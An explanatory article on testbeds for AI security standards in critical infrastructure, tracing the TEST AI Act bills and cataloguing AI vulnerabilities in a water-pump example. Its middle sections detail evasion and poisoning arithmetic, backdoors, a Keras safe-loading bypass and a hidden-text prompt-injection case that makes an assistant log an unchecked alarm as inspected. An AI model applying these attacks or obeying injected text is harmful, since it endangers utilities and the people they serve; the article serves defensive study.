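# Testbeds for AI cybersecurity standards in critical infrastructure

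## What is an AI security testbed, and what was proposed?

An AI security testbed is a controlled facility or simulated environment in which researchers attack an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or let one attack something else, and measure the result. The same experiment on a working power grid or water plant could cut off a town's electricity or water. Engineers built testbeds for industrial equipment long before the current wave of AI. Using them to write security standards for AI in critical infrastructure is a newer idea, which a group of United States senators put into a bill in 2024. The bill never became law, but its wording is a useful starting point, partly because of what its drafters left open.

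The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* (2001) defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal agencies divide it into 16 sectors, and private companies own and run much of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

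Much critical infrastructure runs on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. OT differs from office information technology (IT), which handles documents and payments. A common OT device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and controls pumps, valves or breakers. A vulnerability is a weakness in a machine, program, setting or working habit that someone can exploit to make a system behave in a way its owner did not intend.

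### One pump, with and without an AI model

Suppose a pump fills a water tower. A sensor in the tower measures the water level and sends the reading to a PLC in the pump house. Many times a second, the PLC runs a short program that compares the level with two stored limits, say 2 metres and 4 metres, and sets the pump's switch. It starts the pump below 2 metres, stops it above 4 metres and changes nothing in between. An operator in a control room watches the level on a screen and can change the limits from there. A database stores past readings.

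Now the water company adds an AI model. The model uses the stored level readings, the weather forecast and the price of electricity to predict how much water the town will use tomorrow, and proposes new limits so that the pump runs when power is cheap. A cautious company has an operator accept or reject each proposal on screen, while a bolder one lets the model write the limits directly to the PLC. Either way, the pump has new dependencies, such as a database, an outside weather service and perhaps the supplier's servers. If the model sets an upper limit of 6 metres for a tower that overflows at 5, the PLC will follow its program and pump until the tower spills, unless an engineer has programmed a safe maximum into the PLC itself.

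Even a model this modest counts as AI under American law. The definition in the U.S. Code (2024), which every version of the bill uses, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans. It therefore covers both chatbots and forecasting models that only advise an operator.

AI can relate to the pump in three ways, as a component, a defender or an attacker. The forecasting model is a component, and the security question is whether an attacker can corrupt its output. The company may also install an anomaly detector as a defender. This is a model that learns the plant's normal behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it, and the question is how many attacks it catches and how many false alarms it raises. Someone outside may use an AI agent, a language model connected to tools with which it takes actions over many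 steps, to look for a way in. The question then is how far the agent gets. These roles overlap. An attacker can also try to fool the anomaly detector, so a laboratory that tests it only against attackers who ignore it has not tested how well it resists being fooled.

A testbed for the pump could take several forms. Engineers can build a small plant with real tanks, pumps and PLCs. They can connect a real PLC to a computer that simulates the water, which is cheaper and lets them simulate flooding the tower as often as they like. Or they can simulate the whole system, including the office computers, in a cyber range, a testbed of simulated networks and machines on which people carry out attacks and defences.

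These testbeds differ from demonstrations because they follow a repeatable routine. The experimenters put the plant into a known starting state and run it undisturbed to get a baseline. They then introduce one specified change, such as a level reading that drifts down by 10 centimetres an hour while the real level stays constant, and record how the model, the PLC and the water respond. They reset everything and repeat the test, and a second laboratory following the same instructions should get roughly the same results. A similar routine can test an AI model alone. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes Mjölnir, a platform that the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed, where users upload a model, run attacks on it and compare its resistance with that of other models.

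### What "standard" can mean

The word "standard" causes more confusion than any of the technical terms, because people use it for quite different documents.

A test method is a written procedure that lets different laboratories measure the same property in the same way. For the pump's anomaly detector, it would specify how far, how fast and how many times the experimenters shift the level reading, and how soon an alarm must sound to count as a detection. The method produces a number, but it does not have to set a passing score.

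Required security controls are things an operator must do or have. They might bar the AI model from writing to the PLC, or require the supplier to sign its training data so that the company can detect tampering. An auditor can check the controls one by one, and a regulator with the legal power can punish a company that fails.

A voluntary guide describes good practice, but a water company can adopt all, part or none of it without breaking the law.

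In practice, rules depend on test methods. A rule that a detector must catch 95% of attacks is almost meaningless until a test method specifies which attacks. Test methods don't depend on rules in the same way, since a laboratory can publish an excellent one that no rule ever mentions.

The American proposal centres on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI standards and guidance are mostly voluntary. In the U.S. Code's section on AI standards, Congress told NIST to work with others on a voluntary risk management framework and authorised it to support "voluntary consensus standards", which interested parties agree on in open processes. Congress also barred the framework from requiring any specific technology product. A NIST testbed could therefore produce a test method or a guide, but any duty on water companies to follow it would have to come from elsewhere.

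### The TEST AI Act

NIST already had legal authority to build testbeds. In August 2022, Congress added a subsection to the same part of the U.S. Code that allows the agency's director to build them but does not require it. Under the subsection, the director "may establish testbeds", including virtual ones, to examine what leads to failures of AI systems or attacks on them.

Senator Ben Ray Luján and five colleagues from both parties introduced the Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act (TEST AI Act) on 30 October 2023. The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2024), a later official print, shows the original wording struck out, followed by its replacement. The original required NIST's director to establish testbeds in coordination with the Secretary of Energy. The testbeds were to support AI guardrails, examine the risks of misuse and evaluate vulnerabilities.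 An agreement between the Departments of Commerce and Energy also had to provide for yearly assessments of AI misuse and, if necessary, a classified testbed, with weapons of mass destruction as the main concern. The original wording does not include the term "critical infrastructure".

*Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, a one-page summary from the Office of Senator Luján, attributes the bill to the sponsors' concerns about inaccurate data and models, data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from), malicious use, and leaks of sensitive or classified data. The sponsors paired NIST with the Energy Department because NIST had experience in AI risk management and they considered the department, through its national laboratories, the only agency with the computing and data resources to build and test advanced AI.

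The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2024* (2024), a substitute by Luján and Senator John Thune, added critical infrastructure to the proposal and replaced the permanent duty with a pilot program to find out whether such testbeds are feasible and advisable. It defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous and replicable testing" of tools and technologies, to help evaluate their functionality, performance and security. NIST and the Energy Department would have had to set up at least one. The testbeds' purposes included supporting AI standards for identifying, evaluating and mitigating "cyber, data, and network vulnerabilities" whose exploitation would create substantial risks to critical infrastructure or national security.

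That clause is hard to classify using the terms above. Identifying and evaluating vulnerabilities calls for test methods, while mitigating them sounds more like security controls or a guide, and nothing in the text obliges anyone to follow the result. The role of AI is also unclear. "Artificial intelligence standards" for finding vulnerabilities could mean standards for the weaknesses of AI systems, or for AI tools that search for weaknesses in other systems. The bill defines blue-teaming as an independent technical review of the security of an AI system, which suggests that AI is the component under attack. A parallel passage, on developing AI systems "to identify, evaluate, and mitigate" vulnerabilities, reads more naturally as AI in the defender's role. The 2023 drafters had also covered AI as an attacker, under "misuse". The substitute never uses that word, and only its mention of weapons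 proliferation recalls the idea.

The program was to focus primarily on AI systems that federal agencies use or are considering. This only partly matches the infrastructure clause. Some federal bodies run their own dams and power lines, but a private water company's forecasting model would have been outside that primary focus unless an agency used the same product.

The timetable was specific:

- The pilot had to begin within a year of enactment.
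- NIST and the Energy Department had a further year to develop metrics for its effectiveness.
- The first evaluation was due within three years of the start, with at least one a year after that, and the findings went to Congress.
- The program ended seven years after enactment.

If the start had come as late as permitted, Congress would have received about four evaluations. The drafters tied the metrics to aims that included improving the security of federal AI systems, creating testbeds and supporting testing standards. They did not ask for evidence that infrastructure operators who followed such a standard became safer.

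The substitute would also have repealed the 2022 subsection under which NIST "may" build testbeds. If the bill had passed and Congress had done nothing further, NIST would have had less explicit authority over AI testbeds after the seventh year than it had at the start, because the pilot would have expired while the repeal stayed in force.

The Senate's commerce committee approved the bill with a substitute on 31 July 2024 and reported it on 17 December, according to The Lobby News' *TEST AI Act of 2024*. By then the committee had replaced a one-sentence provision on research security with several pages on screening foreign visitors to the national laboratories. The bill stalled before a floor vote, as CDO Magazine's *Senate Reintroduces Bill for AI Testbed Program* (2025) noted, and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

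Luján and four of the original sponsors reintroduced the bill on 7 May 2025 with a rather different text. The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025) provides for a pilot program on "measurement standards" for AI systems that federal agencies use, which in the terms above means test methods. A working group of at most ten people from government, industry and universities would write a strategy. NIST would then build testbeds to try out the strategy, and outside reviewers would assess the results before the next round. The bill adds the word "transparent" to the definition of a testbed. It drops the critical infrastructure clause, red-teaming and blue-teaming, the seven-year end date and the repeal of NIST's existing authority. Security remains as one of eight properties to measure, which also include reliability, privacy and data bias. The bill's only example of a security problem is a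 system that leaks data.

The narrower bill is defensible because NIST specializes in measurement, and a sound method for measuring leaks or robustness would be as useful to a water company as to a tax office. But the bill no longer requires anyone to connect a model to equipment such as a pump and test the physical effects. The schedule is also tight. If every preparatory step took its full allowance (180 days for the agreement between the departments, 90 more to form the working group, and a year for the strategy), about three months would remain before the two-year deadline for the testbeds.

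As of July 2026, the 2025 bill had not moved past its referral to committee on the day it was introduced, according to Modern Action's tracking page, *Contact Congress about S. 1633*. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the November elections. This bill will also lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. Four senators, including Marsha Blackburn, who also sponsors the TEST AI Act, have reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, a broader bill with its own testbed program, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*.

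### What the 2024 clause leaves undefined

The 2024 drafters used the 2001 statute's definition of "critical infrastructure" and defined "national security" narrowly, as protection from foreign aggression and not of the general welfare. They did not define "substantial risks". The text's only example, the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, gives a water utility little guidance. The wording about vulnerabilities that "if exploited" would create such risks suggests that the threshold depends on the consequences of an attack, not its likelihood. It is unclear whether leaving 5,000 people without water for a day would meet that threshold.

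Earlier experience suggests that such gaps get filled badly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Homeland Security asked the states to nominate assets for a national list of critical assets. The list grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and an inspector general found petting zoos on it. After 2009 the department judged nominations against thresholds for deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and effects on national security, and by May 2021 a prioritised list held 1,404 assets. But some states said they lacked the expertise to model the effects of a failure, and users of the list told government auditors that it was of little use. Still, a testbed could measure an outcome against thresholds of that kind, whereas it cannot measure whether an outcome is "substantial".

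The terms "cyber, data, and network" are also undefined, and the categories overlap. Suppose an intruder logs in to the water company with a stolen password, crosses an open link from the office computers to the pump-house database, and alters a month of stored level readings. The AI model then learns the wrong limits from those readings. The stolen password looks like a cyber vulnerability, the open link like a network one, and the unprotected readings like a data one. A laboratory that reproduced this single incident on a testbed would have to decide for itself whether to report one vulnerability or three.

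## What data, network and cyber vulnerabilities does AI add to infrastructure?

A laboratory can settle that count by sorting vulnerabilities according to what the attacker exploits. A data vulnerability lets someone corrupt or recover the values that a model learns from or reads. A network vulnerability is a connection that lets someone reach the model, or reach other equipment through it. A cyber vulnerability is a weakness in software or in the accounts that protect all this. The software includes the model file, the libraries that run it and the way a language model handles text. By this method, the water company had three vulnerabilities, which the intruder combined into one attack.

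*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) uses five layers (data, software, storage, system and network), while the bill uses three terms. A poorly protected database of readings falls under storage in the paper's scheme, but could count as either data or cyber under the bill.

NIST's taxonomy AI 100-2 E2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), supplies most of the vocabulary for attacks on the model itself. It classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal. An integrity attack makes the model give wrong outputs, an availability attack makes it slow or useless, and a privacy attack extracts information from it. For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, meaning attempts to get around the owner's restrictions.

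The taxonomy also covers what an attacker can access or control, which matters most to a plant operator, who decides what access to restrict. An attacker may control some of the training data, the inputs to a running model, or the model and its source code. Some can only send queries and read the answers. With language models, an attacker may also have "resource control", the ability to alter a document or web page that the model will read later. The taxonomy separately classifies attackers by their knowledge of the model, from white-box attackers, who know everything about it, to black-box attackers, who know almost nothing. Many realistic cases lie in between.

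Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on the computers that run the AI to other taxonomies, so their report covers very little of the network class. It does cover most of the data class, along with prompt injection and poisoned models.

### Falsified inputs

Evasion means changing a model's input while it is in use so that it gives a wrong output. The attacker leaves the model alone and needs control of only some of the values it reads, such as a sensor signal or a temperature from a weather service. In mathematical terms, the attacker solves an optimisation problem:

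$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the true input, $y$ the correct answer and $L$ a measure of the model's error. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ to the input that makes the error largest. The bound $\varepsilon$ limits the change, usually to a size that operators would not notice.

A load forecast predicts how much electricity customers will use, so that the utility can schedule enough generation. Suppose a linear summer forecast adds 60 megawatts (MW) of air conditioning demand for every degree of predicted temperature in each of five towns. An attacker who can falsify each temperature by at most 1 degree can raise all five by 1 degree and shift the forecast by 5 × 60 = 300 MW. This is the largest possible shift, because changing any town's temperature by less, or in the opposite direction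 from the others, would reduce the total. For any linear model with the same limit on the change to each input, the largest shift is that limit multiplied by the sum of the model's weights (here, 60 MW per degree for each town), ignoring their signs.

Ordinary weather errors tend to do less damage because they partly cancel. If the five temperatures had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the resulting forecast error would have a standard deviation of 60 × √5, or about 134 MW. Errors in neighbouring towns are usually correlated, so the real gap is smaller. Still, good accuracy on past weather is a poor guide to the worst case.

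Testers choose the bound, so a test method has to state it. An attacker who controls only one town's temperature data can move the same forecast by 60 MW, so two laboratories that assume different levels of access would report very different numbers for the same model.

An attacker may not find it hard to access the data that load forecasting models use. According to *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), these models often take their weather data from outside services, which are easier to tamper with than the calculations that estimate the state of the grid. If all the temperatures come from one service, the attacker only has to break into that one. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the attacker does not know the model's parameters. Even so, in simulations with real load data, changing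 temperatures by a few degrees raised operating costs and could even lead to load shedding, in which a utility cuts off some customers to keep the rest supplied.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker without access to a model's parameters has two main options. The attacker can train a substitute model, develop an attack against it and hope that the attack also works on the real one. Alternatively, the attacker can send the real model many slightly different inputs and infer from its answers which changes do the most harm. Recent methods for attacking classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is not many for a model that answers automatically.

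False sensor readings can deceive the pump's anomaly detector in the same way, but they must be physically possible. For example, the reported water level cannot rise while the pump is off and the town is drawing water. Attack methods designed for images ignore such constraints and tend to produce impossible readings. The attack is therefore harder but still possible, since earlier experiments have misled detectors by altering only some of the sensor signals.

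The best-known mitigation is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to answer them correctly. It takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. Randomised smoothing, which finds the model's most likely answer when random noise is added to the input, can prove that small changes will not alter the result, but only for some inputs. Formal verification also provides mathematical proofs, but it does not yet scale to large models. Vassilev and colleagues also report that newly published defences have a poor record, with one team of researchers getting past 13 of them.

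A utility could instead compare its weather feed with a second provider's. This would catch a falsification of 10 degrees, but it would not reliably catch one of 1 degree, because unaltered forecasts often differ by that much. The falsification in the 300 MW attack falls within this normal variation. If every such difference set off an alarm, operators would soon ignore it.

### Corrupted training data

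Poisoning means corrupting the data or model during training so that the model later misbehaves. The attacker needs write access to something used in training, such as the database of past readings, an engineer's export file or, if the model retrains on live data, the sensors.

This can take very little corrupted data, as the pump's anomaly detector shows. The detector predicts each level reading, and the gap between the prediction and the measurement is called a residual. To set the alarm threshold, engineers collect 10,000 residuals from normal operation, sort them from smallest to largest and take the 9,900th value, the 99th percentile. Say this is 4 centimetres. About 1% of normal readings will then cause a false alarm, which the company accepts.

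An attacker now adds 200 residuals of 60 centimetres to the collection, all larger than any genuine one. At one reading a minute, that is less than three and a half hours of false data in a week of readings. The sorted list has 10,200 entries, and its 99th percentile is entry 10,098. The genuine residuals fill only the first 10,000 places, so the threshold is now one of the attacker's values, 60 centimetres, and the detector will accept a level reading that is half a metre out.

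The effect is abrupt. Fifty inserted values would move the threshold only to the 9,950th genuine residual, but 102 are enough to let the attacker set it. At the 99.9th percentile, 11 are enough. Operators like high percentiles because they reduce false alarms, but a higher percentile also makes the detector easier to poison in this way. An engineer can block this particular attack by setting a fixed ceiling on the threshold, provided someone knows how large a residual the plant can safely tolerate.

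Each time engineers retrain an AI attack detector, attackers get another chance to corrupt it. Pumps wear and sensors drift, so engineers update detectors with recent readings to keep false alarms from increasing. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) identifies this practice as a weakness that attackers can exploit. In the version of the attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker feeds the detector imitations of a corrupted sensor's signal during training, so that the detector later treats the real attack as normal operation.

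*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports on poisoning attacks against autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress and rebuild normal readings and flag readings they rebuild poorly. The results suggested that these detectors resist poisoning better than models that classify images or malware. But the results cover only one family of detectors and the attacks available in early 2020, so they are a reason to test a given detector rather than assume it is safe.

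Data can also be poisoned by accident, as when a missing label or a badly merged export leaves readings from a past attack in a file marked "normal". In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) imitated such mistakes with records from a water treatment testbed. They found that inserted attack records did far more damage than random noise added to normal records. They set all alarm thresholds with clean data, so the experiment measures damage to what the detector learned as normal and does not cover the threshold trick described above.

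Some poisoning leaves the model's general performance intact. Doctored training examples can teach the model a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it misbehave when a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears. A detector with a backdoor might work well for months and ignore an overflowing tower only if a particular valve opens and closes twice beforehand. Routine accuracy checks can expose poisoning that degrades the whole model, but they will miss a backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger.

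The main mitigation is to protect and screen the training data. Access controls and digital signatures make stored readings harder to alter, but a signature doesn't help if the sensor's readings were false before the database signed them. Screening removes examples that differ from the rest. It works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data than when there is only a small set of poisoned examples that are hard to spot. It can also remove records of rare but genuine events, such as a burst pipe, that the detector should be trained on.

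### What a model gives away

Data can leak through a trained model even if nobody steals the database. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. Models tend to fit training examples more closely than new ones, so an unusually small error on a record suggests that the model was trained on it. A simple and common version compares the record's error with the average error on training examples. Reconstruction attacks recover the training records themselves, in whole or part. Researchers have done this for some neural networks using only the parameters, so a company that sends a trained model to a supplier may also be sending some of its data.

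Membership inference, which reveals whether a record was in a model's training data, is a serious risk for a hospital because presence in a study of a rare disease reveals a diagnosis. It does little harm alone to a water company, where it might confirm that last Tuesday's level readings were in the training set. Property inference and model extraction are more useful to an attacker there. Property inference recovers general facts about the training data, which might include how often the plant runs on its backup pump. Model extraction produces an approximate copy of the model, on which the attacker can practise evasion without alerting anyone.

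The training database may be a more valuable target for attackers than the model. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that collecting a plant's operational data in one place helps attackers plan more precise physical damage. A company creates such a target when it gathers readings once kept on 30 separate controllers to train a forecasting model.

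Differential privacy is the strongest mitigation against membership inference and reconstruction. It adds noise during training to cap how much any single record can influence the model. More noise gives more privacy and usually less accuracy. Differential privacy protects individual records, but a plant's secrets are often patterns that thousands of records share, such as a pump's usual limits. Studies of differential privacy against property inference have reported negative results, and it offers no guarantee against copying the model.

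### Connections into and out of the plant

Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. According to CISA and its partners, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models work at the business levels and may use data exported from the plant. Readings therefore have to travel up the levels, and if the AI controls anything, its instructions have to travel down.

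Data often travels part of the way over protocols with no authentication. Plain Modbus, which is decades old and still common, carries a device address, a command and some values, but no proof of who sent them. Anyone with access to that part of the network can send a false level reading or change a value in a PLC. This weakness exists with or without AI, and an intruder who can command the pump directly has little need to fool a model. The AI is a more useful target for an intruder who can alter readings but cannot command the controller, for instance at the gateway that copies data to the office. AI also spreads the damage, because a single false reading may enter the forecast and the anomaly detector immediately and the training data later.

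The usual mitigations are to divide the network into separate zones and to use protocol versions that authenticate messages, but many old devices do not support these versions. Authentication also proves only which device sent a reading, so false readings from a tampered sensor can still pass the check.

Cloud links are a newer opening for attackers, and one that plants create deliberately. If the supplier runs the forecasting model on its own servers, the plant sends readings out over the internet and receives pump limits in return. An attacker may need only a stolen supplier password or a badly configured cloud account to send forged limits through a connection that the plant's firewall already permits. If the supplier has 50 customers, the attacker has the same opportunity at 50 plants. An attacker can also block or overload the link, so the PLC needs safe stored limits to fall back on.

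A data diode, a device that physically lets traffic flow only one way, closes the inbound route. It suits a model that only advises people in an office. If the company wants the PLC to use the model's limits, it has to either reopen an inbound path to send them automatically or have an operator type them in, which loses some of the convenience that led it to buy the system. A safe maximum programmed into the PLC is useful either way, since it blocks any limit above it, whether forged or mistaken.

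AI agents add connections that the network diagram may not show. An agent that investigates pump faults might have tools for reading the level database, searching email and changing PLC settings. Even if each tool is properly authorised, together they create a path from an outsider's email to the pump. The firewall doesn't block this path because the traffic is permitted and comes from a trusted machine. An attacker can use the path by placing misleading text or data where the agent will read it, without breaking into the agent's computer.

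The main mitigation is to give an agent as few permissions as possible, and especially to keep any agent that reads outside material from using tools that change the plant. This limits the damage a deceived agent can do but does not prevent the deception, and each permission removed makes the agent less useful. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues described security research on agents as still in its early stages. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) recommends limiting all automation in such systems.

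### Tampered models and the software around them

Few water companies will train a model from scratch. Most will buy one or adapt one from a public collection. An attacker can therefore get into a company's systems by altering the model or its software before the company receives it, which is called a supply-chain attack.

A downloaded model can contain malicious code, or its parameters can have been tampered with. Many developers store models in Python's pickle format, which can execute commands as soon as a program opens the file. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a large public platform for sharing models, and according to Smith and Ingram the same weakness was still appearing there a year later. Tampering with the parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, can add a backdoor of the kind described above. Such a model may contain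 no malicious code, so a scanner that looks for suspicious commands will miss the backdoor.

Attackers can also get in through software libraries. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. PyTorch, a widely used AI library, had a component of the same name that developers were supposed to get from a different index. The installation tool gave priority to the public index, so it downloaded the attacker's package, which collected usernames, system settings and files from the user's home folder. On an engineer's workstation at a plant, those files could easily include passwords for the control network.

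Digital signatures and checksums let a buyer confirm that a file has not changed since the supplier approved it, but not that the model was clean when the supplier approved it. Opening new models on an isolated computer protects the plant from code that runs immediately, though a backdoor may stay dormant throughout the trial. Safe-loading modes also give partial protection. Newer versions of Keras, another AI library, can block custom code inside model files, but they still load some old-format files unsafely to stay compatible, so an attacker can get around the block by saving the file in the old format.

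Engineers often quantise a model, storing its parameters with less precision so that it fits on a small device, and some modern PLCs run lightweight models. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker can prepare a language model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully after quantisation. A laboratory that tested only the supplier's original file would miss the harmful behaviour, so it has to test the quantised version, on the intended hardware if possible.

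Serving software, which passes requests to a model and handles its answers, has the same kinds of flaws as other software. LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting language models to data and other programs, had a math component that ran the model's output as Python code, so an attacker who sent the right question could run their own code on the server. At a plant, that server might also hold the passwords for the level database and the PLC. The remedy is to patch the software and never to run a model's output without strict checks. Patching is slower in a plant than in an office because an update may require a shutdown and safety tests.

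### Instructions hidden in text

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. The indirect form matters more to a plant, because the attacker only needs to control a resource the model reads, and the victim is usually the legitimate user.

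Suppose the water company has an assistant that reads contractors' maintenance reports and updates the inspection schedule. Someone adds white text to a white page of a report, instructing the assistant to record the overflow alarm as inspected. The operator sees nothing odd in the report, the assistant updates the schedule, and nobody checks the alarm. If the assistant had more powerful tools, hidden text could also make it forward network diagrams to an outsider or request a new pump limit. Smith and Ingram mention a real flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365's Copilot, where documents meant to guide the assistant could have caused it to leak data.

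The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data together as one stretch of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for data such as a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, but current language models have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from data.

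Developers can train a model to give more weight to its operator's instructions, mark outside text as untrusted, or use a second model to look for suspicious passages. These measures all reduce the number of successful attacks, but none gives full protection. Full protection may be impossible even in theory, because if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest designing systems on the assumption that injection will sometimes succeed. At the water company, a person would have to confirm the alarm inspection, whatever the assistant had written in the schedule.

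### Which of these are new?

Many of these vulnerabilities would be familiar to an engineer who had never used AI. The table sorts the vulnerabilities by the bill's three terms (data, network and cyber), adds a second term where the classes overlap, and separates the vulnerabilities AI introduces from those it inherits.

| Vulnerability | Bill's word | What the attacker needs | New with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
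| Evasion | Data; network if readings travel unprotected | Control of some live inputs | False readings are old; choosing them to mislead a learned model is new |
| Poisoning | Data; cyber if a stolen login opens the database | Write access to training data | New |
| Leakage through a model | Data | Queries or a copy of the model | New, unlike theft of the database |
| Unauthenticated protocols | Network | A foothold on the plant network | Old |
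| Cloud links | Network; cyber if a stolen account opens them | Access to the supplier or cloud account | Old, but hosted models give plants a reason to add more |
| Agents' tool connections | Network and cyber | Control of something the agent reads | New in this form |
| Malicious code in model files and libraries | Cyber | A place in the supply chain | Old method in a new kind of file |
| Backdoors in model parameters | Cyber and data | Control of training or of the model file | New |
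| Flaws in serving software | Cyber | The ability to send requests | Old |
| Prompt injection | Cyber and data | Control of text that the model reads | New, with an old relative in SQL injection |

The distinction affects what a testbed is needed for. An auditor can find most of the old vulnerabilities with existing tools, and anyone can fix the LangChain flaw by installing a patch. The load forecast can't be patched in the same way, because the weights that let an attacker shift it by 300 MW also make it useful on a hot day. The utility can only measure how far an attacker could shift the forecast, decide how much it can tolerate, and limit what the forecast controls.

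The new attacks are not necessarily the likely ones. Smith and Ingram argue that a conventional cyberattack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than a mathematical attack on the model, provided the intruder has access to the system. The limited evidence about real attackers fits this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages for which a commercial detector of fraudulent pages had given uncertain results. The researchers identified 100 of them as attempts to evade the detector. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than solving an optimisation problem.

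Documented cases of poisoning are rarer still, because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases in the taxonomy involve a Microsoft chatbot, Google's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, none of them in an industrial plant. All three kept learning from material that outsiders could submit. An anomaly detector that retrains on readings from an unauthenticated network is exposed to poisoning in much the same way.

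## Why could exploiting these vulnerabilities do substantial harm?

Most attacks on a model produce a wrong number, such as a forecast 300 MW too high or an alarm threshold half a metre too loose. That number causes harm only if a person or system acts on it, the equipment that guards against such mistakes fails, and a service people depend on stops.

Suppose an intruder uses the AI supplier's stolen password to change the limits that the forecasting model sends to the water company's pump house. Either the PLC takes the new limits directly, or a busy operator glances at them and accepts them. The PLC then starts the pump when the water in the tower falls below 0.2 metres instead of 2 metres. The next morning nothing looks wrong at first, because the level always falls when people get up. Then they draw water faster than the pump can replace it, the tower runs dry and the pressure in the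 pipes drops.

An interlock, which is hardware or logic that blocks a dangerous state regardless of commands from other controls, could still prevent this. Here it might be a float switch, wired directly to the pump motor, that starts the pump when the water falls to 1.5 metres. If the switch works, the attack makes the company buy some electricity at the expensive time of day. If the switch is stuck, hydrants and upper floors lose water. Dirty groundwater can also seep into pipes at low pressure, so officials often issue a boil-water notice.

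The damage can then spread beyond the water sector. Tudor (2025) of the Idaho National Laboratory told Congress in *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure* that energy, telecommunications, transport and water systems depend on one another, and that a disruption in one often cascades into the rest. People could die soonest in hospitals. In testimony with the same title at the same hearing, Krejsa (2025) of Carnegie Mellon cited research suggesting that even simple disruptions to hospital computers can raise patient mortality. He conjectured that the harm could be worse if water or power failed too.

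### Putting numbers on the chain

The chance that one utility suffers such a failure in a given year is a product of four probabilities:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(A)\times P(O\mid A)\times P(C\mid A,O)\times P(F\mid A,O,C)$$

$A$ is the event that an intruder gains access, $O$ that the intruder alters the model's output, $C$ that an operator or controller acts on that output, and $F$ that the protective equipment fails to stop the result. The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor after the first covers only the cases where all the earlier steps have happened. The values below are invented for illustration.

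| Step | Invented value | Evidence that could supply a real value |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder gains access within a year | 0.1 | Incident reports, divided by the number of comparable utilities |
| The intruder alters the model's output | 0.5 | Attack tests on the model, at a stated level of access |
| An operator or controller acts on it | 0.4 | Trials with operators at a simulator, or logs of how often they accept bad proposals |
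| Protection fails to stop the result | 0.05 | Attacks on real protective equipment connected to a simulated plant |

The product is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one failure per utility every thousand years on average. If a failure cuts off 20,000 people for a day, the expected loss per utility is 20 person-days a year. Spread to other sectors, such as the closure of a hospital, would increase the expected loss without changing the probability of failure. Analysts could estimate this spread from records of past outages and models of which services depend on which.

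The access term is the hardest to estimate. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* gives a count for July 2026, and Tudor puts the number of US water and wastewater facilities at more than 170,000, which implies a rate of roughly 0.06% for the month. But the attackers chose systems that were exposed to the internet, so this rate is too low for a utility with a PLC on a cellular modem and too high for one without. It also covers attacks on controllers, not on AI models. Tudor also reports that over 70% of surveyed US water systems fall short of basic cybersecurity practices, but that figure doesn't measure how often systems are attacked.

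Other statistics combine several steps. Robert M. Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, testified alongside Zetter (2025) at *Fully Operational*, a congressional hearing on attacks against infrastructure. He said that criminals attack industrial organisations thousands of times a year. About 75% of those attacks cause some disruption, and about 25% cause a full shutdown. In the illustration, only 1% of intrusions end in a failure (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05). These figures are consistent because ransomware can stop a company's work without fooling a model or defeating an interlock.

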